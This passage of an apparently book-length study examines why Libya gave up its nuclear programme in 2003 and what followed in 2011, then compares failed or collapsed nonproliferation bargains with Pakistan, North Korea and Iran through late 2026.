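Unlike Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited finished nuclear weapons, Libya had none to surrender in 2003, despite having spent more than thirty years trying to buy or build one. It was also an enemy of the United States, which had bombed it in 1986 and made covert efforts to overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In return for giving up his weapons programme, Gaddafi most wanted the Americans to leave him in power.

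### A programme bought in pieces

Gaddafi seized power in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear bomb the following year. He admitted in 2004 that his government had not considered where or against whom it might use one, according to Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*. China, Pakistan and India refused to sell him a finished weapon. During the 1970s he gave Pakistan's programme between $100 million and $500 million, and got little in return except training for some of his scientists. The Soviet Union sold Libya a research reactor on condition that it ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. Libyan scientists later used the reactor for secret experiments and separated a small amount of plutonium.

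A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found machines standing idle because Libya lacked trained staff. A plant for converting uranium arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and nobody put it together until 1998.

Libya made its most serious purchases from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose smuggling network sold centrifuges for enriching uranium. Libyan intelligence approached him in 1995, and the first equipment arrived two years later. Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who “Won” Libya?* that Libya received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. It also bought cylinders of uranium gas and, in late 2001 or early 2002, the blueprint for a weapon. It tested its centrifuges successfully in 2002, though without uranium in them. Reardon writes that by 2003 Libya had linked nine centrifuges of an older design and was receiving parts for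 the 10,000 it had ordered.

Intelligence estimates at the time suggested that Libya could build a warhead by 2007. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq, later told the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. She calls their estimate unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, and describes projects that collapsed one after another because the Libyan state was too weak to manage them. But if senior officials believed the estimate, they thought they were giving up a weapon they could soon have had, and they would have expected a reward to match.

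### Lockerbie comes first

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain blamed Libya. In 1992 and 1993, after Gaddafi refused to hand over two suspects, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on air travel, arms sales and some oil equipment.

By 1997 African and Arab governments wanted the sanctions lifted, and President Nelson Mandela of South Africa supported a compromise. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands. The Security Council would suspend its sanctions once the suspects arrived, while separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, this division mattered because it allowed Gaddafi to concede one issue at a time.

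Gaddafi suspected that the trial would become a means of overthrowing him. In February 1999 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, wrote to assure him that the American and British governments would not use the suspects to undermine his regime. The men arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April, and the sanctions stopped. Reardon finds that both governments kept their word about the trial, which made it easier for Gaddafi to risk larger concessions later.

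Secret talks between Libyan, American and British officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer because its intelligence showed no urgent nuclear danger and the families of the Lockerbie victims wanted their case settled first. The Americans suspended the talks in 2000, fearing a leak during the presidential election campaign. President George W. Bush's administration resumed them in October 2001, after Libya had helped it against al-Qaeda, which was also Gaddafi's enemy.

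In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families of the Lockerbie victims $2.7 billion, about $10 million for each victim. It would pay $4 million per victim once the UN lifted its sanctions permanently, another $4 million once the United States lifted its own, and the last $2 million once Washington removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The families had been the main domestic obstacle to better US relations with Libya, and they now stood to gain if relations improved. Libya also accepted responsibility for the bombing in a letter to the Security Council, and the Council permanently ended its sanctions in September.

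### The talks of 2003

The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had prepared the way for a deal on weapons. In August 2002 one of his ministers raised the subject with Gaddafi and got an encouraging answer. Bush reportedly agreed with Blair the next month that a deal would bring normal relations, and Blair wrote to Gaddafi to say so. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Saif al-Islam contacted British intelligence to propose talks.

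The Libyans at first concealed how much nuclear work they had done because they expected a full confession to anger the United States and Britain. American and British officers eased this worry by revealing some of what they already knew. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, each new Libyan admission covered only what the two countries had already discovered.

In early October American and allied officials stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, and found centrifuge parts from Khan's network on board. Reardon notes that Libya may have known about the operation in advance or even tipped off the officials. Either way, Libya could no longer play down its programme, and it soon let American and British technical teams visit laboratories and weapons sites.

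Gaddafi still wanted an assurance that the United States would give up the aim of removing him. British officials negotiated the final wording. They had also persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton out of the talks. Bolton, an under secretary of state, favoured overthrowing the regime. On 13 December American soldiers captured the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein, and the sight of him on television made Gaddafi hesitate until another telephone call from the other side reassured him. The negotiators settled the terms in London on 16 December, and Libya's foreign minister announced them three days later. Libya undertook to:

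- end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and destroy its chemical weapons
- declare its nuclear activities to the IAEA and accept immediate inspections
- give up missiles able to carry 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres.

The American side of the bargain was much less explicit. William Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalls that there was no presidential directive and no cable with negotiating instructions. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed members of the Libyan negotiating team, still finds it unclear what the Americans and British promised about Libya's security, or how each side understood those promises. The Libyans asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, though the American and British negotiators indicated that their countries would sell Libya military equipment.

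### Equipment out, sanctions lifted

The head of the IAEA visited Libya within days of the announcement (Vandewalle, 2008, *The Origins and Parameters of Libya's Recent Actions*). By the end of January 2004, aircraft had taken the weapon designs, uranium gas and centrifuges to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. In the next phase, workers shipped out roughly 1,000 tons of other equipment and removed the highly enriched fuel that Russia had supplied for the research reactor. Inspectors then spent much of 2004 reconstructing the programme's history. The two sides had not agreed on a timetable. According to Reardon, the United States rewarded Libya as it finished each phase.

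| Date | What Libya did | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects | Suspension of UN sanctions |
| July 1999 | Reached an agreement over a policewoman whom a gunman in its London mission had killed | Diplomatic relations with Britain |
| September 2003 | Accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and began paying compensation | Permanent end of UN sanctions |
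| February 2004 | Gave up its most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents | End of the American travel ban, and permission for American oil companies to negotiate their return |
| April to June 2004 | Gave up the rest of its nuclear equipment | Easing of American trade sanctions and an American liaison office in Tripoli |
| September 2004 | Helped inspectors reconstruct its programme | End of most remaining American trade and financial sanctions |
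| 2006 | No new nuclear step | Removal from the American terrorism list, full diplomatic relations and a British letter on security |

In its letter, signed that June, Britain promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. This was the same kind of assurance that Ukraine received in the Budapest Memorandum, and it did not oblige Britain to defend Libya.

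Kerr reports that Libya gave IAEA inspectors prompt access to people and places beyond what its legal agreements required. The agency closed its investigation in September 2008. Its final report found that Libya's earlier account of its purchases had been incomplete, but the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that the gaps did not suggest Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability.

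Libya gave up the most valuable parts of its programme within six weeks of the announcement, before it had received most of the American rewards, whereas Ukraine had received reactor fuel in instalments as its warheads left. Libya could then do little if the United States delayed. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 but kept Libya on the terrorism list until 2006. By then Libya's offer to pay the last instalment of compensation for the Lockerbie bombing had expired, and it did not pay. A wider agreement on claims settled the matter in 2008.

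The officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated. The end of sanctions had not revived the economy as they had hoped, and they complained of being treated as second-class participants at international meetings. They also resented how the American and British governments had presented the agreement. The Libyans had wanted to avoid any suggestion that they feared sharing Iraq's fate, but had gone along with an announcement that let the two governments claim a success while failing to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Some of these complaints date from before the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list, and Libya's badly run economy would have limited the gains from trade in any case. Still, she concludes that many officials regretted the decision to give up the programme within two years of making it.

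### Why Gaddafi agreed

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision. Cheney liked to say that Gaddafi had come forward five days after Saddam's capture. The capture cannot explain the decision, because Libya had been discussing its weapons for nine months and had already let in the technical teams. The invasion itself is a more plausible cause. Saif al-Islam approached the British just before it began, and Libya had some reason to fear that it might be next. In December 2002 a classified appendix to an American strategy document had named Libya among the countries of most concern, under a policy that included pre-emptive attack. Rashed (2025), in *From Tripoli to Tehran*, quotes a 2001 message in which Bush told Gaddafi to get rid of his weapons or the United States would destroy them.

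Reardon rejects this explanation and credits inducements. He says Washington made no threats to Libya in this period, which is hard to reconcile with the message Rashed quotes, if it is genuine. His other arguments are more persuasive. The air strikes of 1986 were a far more direct threat to Gaddafi than the war in Iraq, and Libya answered them with more terrorism. By late 2003 the American army was tied down in two countries. Iran and North Korea faced greater pressure from Washington but carried on with their nuclear work. Libya had also been hinting since 1992 that it would bargain over its weapons.

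These hints are weaker evidence than Reardon suggests. Libya made its largest purchases after giving them, and it obtained the weapon blueprint more than two years after its offer to Indyk. Reardon describes the purchases as a hedge in case the talks failed. That is plausible, but it does not explain why Gaddafi stopped hedging in 2003. Reardon argues that he stopped because the Lockerbie settlement had finally made a weapons deal possible and because he now believed the Americans would accept him.

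He also argues that the seizure of the BBC China came too late to matter, because Libya had already allowed inspections in September. But elsewhere in the same study he writes that Libya only discussed inspections at the September meeting and that the visits followed the seizure. Jentleson and Whytock also place the visits after the seizure, and they quote an American commission on intelligence that called it "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to scrutiny. The seizure probably explains why Libya then disclosed so much, but it cannot explain why Libya was negotiating, since the talks were already six months old.

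Scholars also dispute the role of sanctions. Jentleson and Whytock consider them an important part of the pressure, while Reardon judges them ineffective. Libya was not short of money when it gave in. Its oil revenue had risen from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. But its oilfields ran on American equipment, and in 1999 the head of the national oil company described searching junkyards for parts to recondition. By then Gaddafi had announced that "the fashion now is the free market and investments," siding with officials who wanted foreign investment against hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West.

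Much of this disagreement is about how to classify the same benefit. Reardon counts renewed trade as an inducement, but American sanctions had cut off that trade, so Pauly's warning against treating the end of a punishment as a gift applies. The sanctions had not forced Gaddafi to disarm during the 1990s, but they gave the United States something to offer him once he wanted a bargain. American companies were also pressing to return.

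Jentleson and Whytock think force played a part but was probably not the most important factor. They point out that at every stage, from the Lockerbie trial to the last days of the weapons talks, the Libyans asked for reassurance that the Americans wanted to change Libya's policies and not its government. *They Will Laugh at Us* goes further, arguing that the Iraq war made the threat of an American attack more credible but also made Gaddafi less confident that the Americans would spare him if he disarmed. This fits his hesitation after Saddam was captured, since the capture should have hurried him if fear alone was driving him.

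Most likely, Gaddafi wanted to end his isolation, the war and the seizure made delay more dangerous, and he agreed to a deal once he thought he would survive it. How much the war contributed is uncertain. Few American documents on the talks are public, and nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's records after 2011. Historians therefore rely heavily on Libyan officials, who had good reason to deny that they had been afraid.

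### The uprising and the air campaign

In February 2011, after revolts had brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, a rebellion broke out against Gaddafi. The rebels took Benghazi, Libya's second city, but by mid-March his forces were advancing on it. The Arab League unexpectedly called for a no-fly zone. President Barack Obama had already said Gaddafi should leave office but had been reluctant to use force. His administration now began pressing the Security Council for a mandate to protect civilians.

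On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973. It authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015, *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011*) but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Two days later an American-led coalition began attacking Libya's air defences and the armoured columns near Benghazi. NATO then took over and ran the campaign for seven months. A group of governments supported the rebels and pressed Gaddafi to step down. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he tried to escape from Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

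The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow Gaddafi and that its intervention made the war about six times as long. It also claims that the uprising was armed from the start and that Gaddafi did not target civilians, which contradicts the case the intervening governments made at the time. Mulcaire, reviewing a more favourable history of the campaign, says NATO ended a bad situation in "the least-bad way possible", though he was not neutral, having helped to lead a group of foreign volunteers who assisted the rebels. Whether or not the intervention was justified, the United States and Britain helped to destroy Gaddafi's government less than eight years after assuring him in 2003 that they would accept it.

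### Was there a promise to break?

No known written promise barred the 2011 intervention. Libya asked for a security guarantee in 2003 but did not get one. The British letter of 2006 dealt with chemical and biological attacks, and there were none in 2011. The strongest case that a promise was broken rests on the assurance that the United States would stop trying to change the Libyan regime if Libya gave up its weapons.

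American officials could argue that they had kept this assurance. They lifted the sanctions, restored relations and did not try to overthrow Gaddafi for more than seven years. The bargain covered terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and it did not promise that other states would stay out if he used his army against a rebellion. The United States had not started the uprising, and the Security Council had approved the use of force, though only to protect civilians.

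Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that one of the hardest considerations for his father in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising against him. If the assurance no longer applied once Libyans rebelled, it did not cover one of the dangers that worried him most. Nobody has published its exact terms, so it is impossible to say whether the Americans broke a condition or Gaddafi imagined a wider promise than they had made.

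### Whether the programme could have protected him

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks that foreign governments would have been much more reluctant to bomb Libya if Gaddafi had possessed nuclear weapons. It is much less likely that he could have had them by 2011. His son's five-year estimate would have had Libya ready around the end of 2008, but it assumed that parts would keep arriving and that Libya's scientists, who had operated nine centrifuges, could run thousands. Braut-Hegghammer argues that dictators who rule weak states through personal power usually lack the institutions to manage such a programme, even with a great deal of foreign help.

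Libya could also no longer count on its supplier, Khan. British and American intelligence had understood the extent of Libya's dealings with him by July 2002, and could have stopped further shipments whether or not Gaddafi signed an agreement. If Gaddafi had refused, he would probably have faced continued American sanctions and the risk of an attack like the one in which Israel destroyed a secret installation in Syria in September 2007. An unfinished programme that hostile intelligence services knew about would have done little to protect him and would have put him in considerable danger.

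In the earlier bargaining model, Libya faced a very high cost of building a bomb, so Gaddafi probably gave up little real security in 2003. He also gained several years of trade and diplomatic acceptance. But he lost a bargaining tool that might have helped him in 2011, because a government with a known, partly built nuclear programme can threaten to resume it, or offer to stop, when it needs concessions.

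### Why later offers became harder to believe

A ruler deciding whether to disarm needs to know whether he will survive afterwards, not only whether the other side will honour its written terms. Neither Gaddafi's compliance with the bargain nor his cooperation against al-Qaeda prevented the intervention. The dispute over his weapons was closed, but a new one arose from events inside Libya, under an American president who had not made the original assurance. A patron's officials can promise to drop one set of grievances, but they cannot easily promise that their successors will stay out of a future crisis, when the disarmed state will have much less to bargain with.

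North Korean and Iranian officials have both cited Gaddafi's fate as a reason to keep their own programmes. Castelli, in *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, argues that other governments have learned from the major powers' unsteady commitment to arms control to treat deterrence as the only reliable protection. Jentleson and Whytock had concluded from Libya in 2006 that a state could win major concessions by convincing an adversary's leader that it did not seek to overthrow him. After 2011 American negotiators could still offer that assurance, but the leaders they dealt with had seen Gaddafi fall after accepting it.

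Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was already clear before the 2011 intervention that other states would hesitate to follow Libya's example, because Libyan officials were so disappointed with the rewards. She suggests that money alone would not have satisfied them, and that a government that gives up a weapons programme may also need public recognition for doing so, even when its ruler is brutal.

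## Offers that failed or came undone: Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, 1981 to 2026

Pakistan, North Korea and Iran also accepted American benefits, or relief from American penalties, in return for limits on their nuclear work. Pakistan and North Korea later built nuclear weapons. Iran kept to its limits until a year after the United States abandoned the agreement, and the two countries have since gone to war. The offers, which included aircraft, reactors, fuel and trade, were much like those accepted by states that disarmed, so the size of the reward alone cannot explain why some bargains held.

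### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's weapons programme in 1972, weeks after India defeated his country and helped its eastern half become independent as Bangladesh. The United States first tried the method it was using in South Korea and persuaded France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant. But A. Q. Khan, who later supplied Libya, had brought centrifuge designs home from a job in the Netherlands, and Pakistan began building an enrichment plant. In April 1979 President Carter cut off most aid under a law barring it to countries that imported enrichment equipment without full inspections.

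Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Carter now needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance, and he offered $400 million in aid. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, dismissed it as "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. Congress exempted Pakistan for the same period from the law Carter had applied.

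Reagan's officials argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. The aid probably did little to reduce that need, because Pakistan feared India and the United States did not promise to help in a war with India. The United States had stopped arms deliveries to Pakistan when such a war broke out in 1965. Pakistani officials also made clear in 1981 that they would not give up the nuclear programme. In practice the United States asked Zia not to test a device and, from 1984, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent.

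Pakistan passed the 5 percent limit within a few years, and the Americans responded with warnings. The CIA was sending weapons to the Afghans through Pakistani military intelligence, so ending aid to Pakistan would have endangered the main American operation against the Soviet Union, as Zia knew.

In 1985 Congress tried to restore a firm condition on aid to Pakistan. The Pressler Amendment let aid continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan kept certifying, and President George H. W. Bush did so in 1989, although American intelligence agencies believed by then that Pakistan could assemble a weapon quickly. The wording made certification easier, because a country that keeps the parts of a bomb separate can be said not to possess a device.

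The last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. Pakistan had already paid about $650 million for more F-16s. The manufacturer finished 28 of them, but the American government put them in storage in Arizona and did not settle the debt until 1998.

Many Pakistanis concluded that the United States had enforced its rule only when it no longer needed Pakistan. American officials replied that Zia had broken his promises on enrichment for years and that by 1990 Pakistan had gone further and made weapon cores. Both complaints have merit. Pakistan had broken the 5 percent limit first, but it had good reason to think that Washington was not serious about it.

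American leverage failed in the 1980s because Washington had more to lose from a break than Zia did. The Americans could press harder by May 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons. President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times to ask him not to respond with a test, offering new aid, repeal of the Pressler Amendment and delivery of the aircraft. He did not offer to defend Pakistan against India. Pakistan had already spent money on the bomb and endured sanctions for it, and its rival had just tested one. It tested its own weapons on 28 May.

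### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 its engineers unloaded the reactor at Yongbyon, whose spent fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

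The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to kill very large numbers of people. Jimmy Carter, by then a private citizen, went to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's ruler, to freeze the nuclear program. American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

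| Promised in 1994 | Position in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| **United States:** organise the supply of two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Workers had poured the first concrete two months earlier |
| **United States:** supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running | Oil still arriving, often late |
| **United States:** give a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | No separate assurance, though a joint statement in 2000 disclaimed hostile intent |
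| **United States:** move towards normal political and economic relations | Some sanctions eased in 2000, no embassies |
| **North Korea:** freeze its own reactors and reprocessing plant, and dismantle them by the time the new reactors were complete | Freeze in force for eight years, no dismantling |
| **North Korea:** stay in the NPT and accept full inspections before key reactor parts arrived | Still a member, with its past plutonium work unexplained |
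| **North Korea:** take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment | Secretly buying centrifuge equipment |

The fuel oil was meant to replace electricity that North Korea would lose by stopping its own reactors. Light-water reactors produce plutonium that is harder to use in weapons, and North Korea would have depended on foreign suppliers to fuel them. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost through a consortium with the United States.

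The agreement was staged, like Ukraine's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel, but each stage took years. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and Clinton struggled each year to get money for the oil. The consortium also had to negotiate contracts, liability rules and safety procedures with North Korea.

The freeze nevertheless held back a large programme. North Korea never finished two bigger reactors it had been building, which could have supplied plutonium for dozens of bombs. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, and American technicians helped seal the spent fuel in canisters.

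### The collapse of 2002

In the late 1990s Khan's network supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges. By the summer of 2002 the CIA had concluded that the country was building a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, raised this in Pyongyang in October, and his delegation reported that a senior official had admitted it. North Korea said the official had only asserted the country's right to have nuclear weapons.

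The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the only member ever to do so. It then separated the plutonium in the stored fuel and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

The American government said North Korea had broken the agreement by secretly starting to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea answered that the reactors were years late, that it had never received the formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and that President George W. Bush had shown his intentions by placing it in an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Some of Bush's officials wanted to end the agreement. One was John Bolton, who also opposed the Libyan talks and later described the uranium intelligence as the hammer he had been looking for.

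The American delays began before the centrifuge purchases but were less serious, because a late reactor could still be finished, while a hidden enrichment plant would have defeated the purpose of the deal. It is less clear that stopping the oil was a sensible response. In 2007 an American intelligence official told Congress that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the enrichment programme was continuing, and by then the United States had lost a plutonium freeze that it could verify. But the doubts about enrichment were excessive, as became clear in 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall containing about 2,000 centrifuges.

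The agreement with North Korea failed two conditions. Inspectors could watch Yongbyon but had no right to search the rest of the country, and keeping the American promise depended on Congress and later on a new president, neither of whom had made it. North Korea's centrifuge purchases do not show whether it planned to cheat from the start or wanted insurance in case the United States broke its promise.

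### What North Korea said about Libya

On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, a spokesman for North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the Libyan disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". He said the Americans had disguised it with talk of security and better relations. Gaddafi's fall gave the North Korean government a public argument for keeping its nuclear weapons, but it cannot explain why North Korea built them, because the country had already tested them in 2006 and 2009.

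The argument returned in 2018 as President Trump prepared to meet Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson. Bolton, now the national security adviser, said in April that he had the "Libya model" in mind, meaning the rapid removal of Libya's equipment in 2004. Kim Kye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, replied in May that the Americans wanted to impose the fate of Libya or Iraq on his country. He also called it absurd to compare a state that had nuclear weapons with one that had barely begun to develop them.

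Trump tried to calm the dispute by saying that Kim would stay in power under a deal. But he then turned Bolton's example of a successful bargain into a threat, describing Libya's fate as total "decimation" and saying that the same would probably happen to North Korea without a deal. Another vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, answered that North Korea had made great sacrifices to build its weapons so that it would avoid ending up like Libya.

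When the two leaders met in Singapore in June, Trump promised "security guarantees" but did not define them. At their second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the main United Nations sanctions ended. Trump wanted much more, and they parted without an agreement. Verification and changes of president would still have been problems, but by then the greatest obstacle was probably the bomb's value to the regime. Kim had a working arsenal and believed it kept him safe.

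### The limits Iran accepted in 2015

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, cited the Libyan example on 21 March 2011, a day before North Korea did. He mocked Gaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto ships and handing it to the West, and told Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own. Four years later he still approved a nuclear agreement, under which Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia but kept its enrichment technology and plants.

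The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, signed off in Vienna on 14 July 2015, was a settlement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran undertook to:

- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, and keep a stock of no more than 300 kilograms
- reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years
- remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced weapon-grade plutonium
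- allow close monitoring, including of its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops.

American officials calculated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran could sell oil freely again and recover tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. As with Libya, most of the reward was the removal of existing penalties. Other American sanctions stayed in force, and many large banks avoided Iran for fear of breaking them.

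President Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate, where he could not have won the two-thirds vote a treaty needs. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions.

Trump objected that the main limits in the 2015 agreement would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, which showed that Iran had preserved records of an earlier weapons project. None of this breached the 2015 limits. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with them, and Trump's own administration had certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017.

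Iran waited a year, hoping that European governments would restore the lost trade, but they could not because European companies cared more about the American market. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. President Biden tried to revive the agreement. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, which Biden had no power to give.

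The Iran deal failed because one US government could not credibly bind the next. Verification worked between 2016 and 2018, and Iran's leaders valued a bomb little enough to accept long-term limits. The case also casts doubt on the idea that letting a disarming state keep some equipment will deter the other side from breaking its promises. Iran kept its centrifuges and later used them to rebuild its programme, but that prospect did not deter Trump from leaving the deal, because he expected renewed sanctions to force Iran into a stricter one.

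Iran's critics argue that Iran defaulted first, and much earlier. They say it never gave an honest account of the weapons research it carried out before 2003, and could not have negotiated in good faith while hiding the records. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for the first time since 2005, a serious charge under the NPT. But the record suggests that the United States was the first to break the 2015 agreement itself.

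### Attacked twice during negotiations

Israel began bombing Iran the day after the board's finding and two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 agreement.

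The strikes ended most of the inspections. That November, Najafi (2025) presented Iran's position to the IAEA's board in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blaming the American and Israeli attacks for the breakdown.

Iran and the United States resumed talks in February 2026. On 28 February, while talks continued, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The heaviest fighting ended in April. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement. Fighting resumed in July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and the 60 days ended on 17 August without a final agreement.

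The 2015 agreement contained no American promise not to attack Iran, and the United States had left it in any case. But a government needs some confidence that negotiating will not leave it exposed, and Iran has now been bombed twice with talks under way or about to resume. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, declared that concessions would not end American hostility, according to Al-Manar's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts Calls for NPT Withdrawal Review* (2026).

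Outsiders also know much less about the programme than they did before the attacks. Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg article on the IAEA's findings of 13 November 2026, reports that the agency cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

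Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report on the same findings, adds that inspectors do not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant is. They have visited only the Bushehr power station since June 2025. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss wider inspections while Trump was publicly threatening more attacks, but said it would resume them once conditions allowed.

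Unlike Gaddafi's Libya, which had surrendered its nuclear programme years before NATO attacked it, Iran had a large enrichment programme and a stock of uranium close to weapons grade when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025. Being close to a bomb gave Iran something to bargain with, but it also gave its enemies a reason to strike before it had one. North Korea avoided an attack in 1994, when it had at most one or two bombs, largely because of its artillery near Seoul. Iranian leaders could conclude from these cases that they need a finished bomb, but trying to build one would again expose them to attack.

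### The debate over leaving the NPT

Iranian politicians have threatened for years to leave the NPT. On 28 March 2026 a member of parliament, Malek Shariati, announced a bill to do so. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect and support new arrangements for peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Shariati's colleagues gave the bill the most urgent status available, but parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026).

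Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliamentary committee on national security, complained that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from nuclear powers. The treaty never promised such protection, but his complaint is politically powerful. Iran had accepted inspections for decades, and its declared facilities became targets. Rezaei also said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

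PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers pressed again for withdrawal in September, submitting a bill to the board. Mohsen Rezaei, head of the secretariat of the Supreme National Security Council, said that month that Iran had not decided and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. According to Xinhua, he said Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons still held, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future".

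The Assembly of Experts went further in its November statement, calling a review of NPT membership and defence doctrine unavoidable. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that withdrawal bills were already registered. He said parliament would pass one quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, which suggests that parliament is waiting for that decision.

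The Foreign Ministry has been more cautious. After the Assembly's statement, its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had informed the ministry of a decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Withdrawal takes effect three months after formal notice, and by late November 2026 there was no sign that Iran had given it. The threat to leave gives Iran some leverage, but actually leaving would end that leverage and could bring another attack.

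## Russia breaks its assurances to Ukraine, and other states take note, 2014 to 2026

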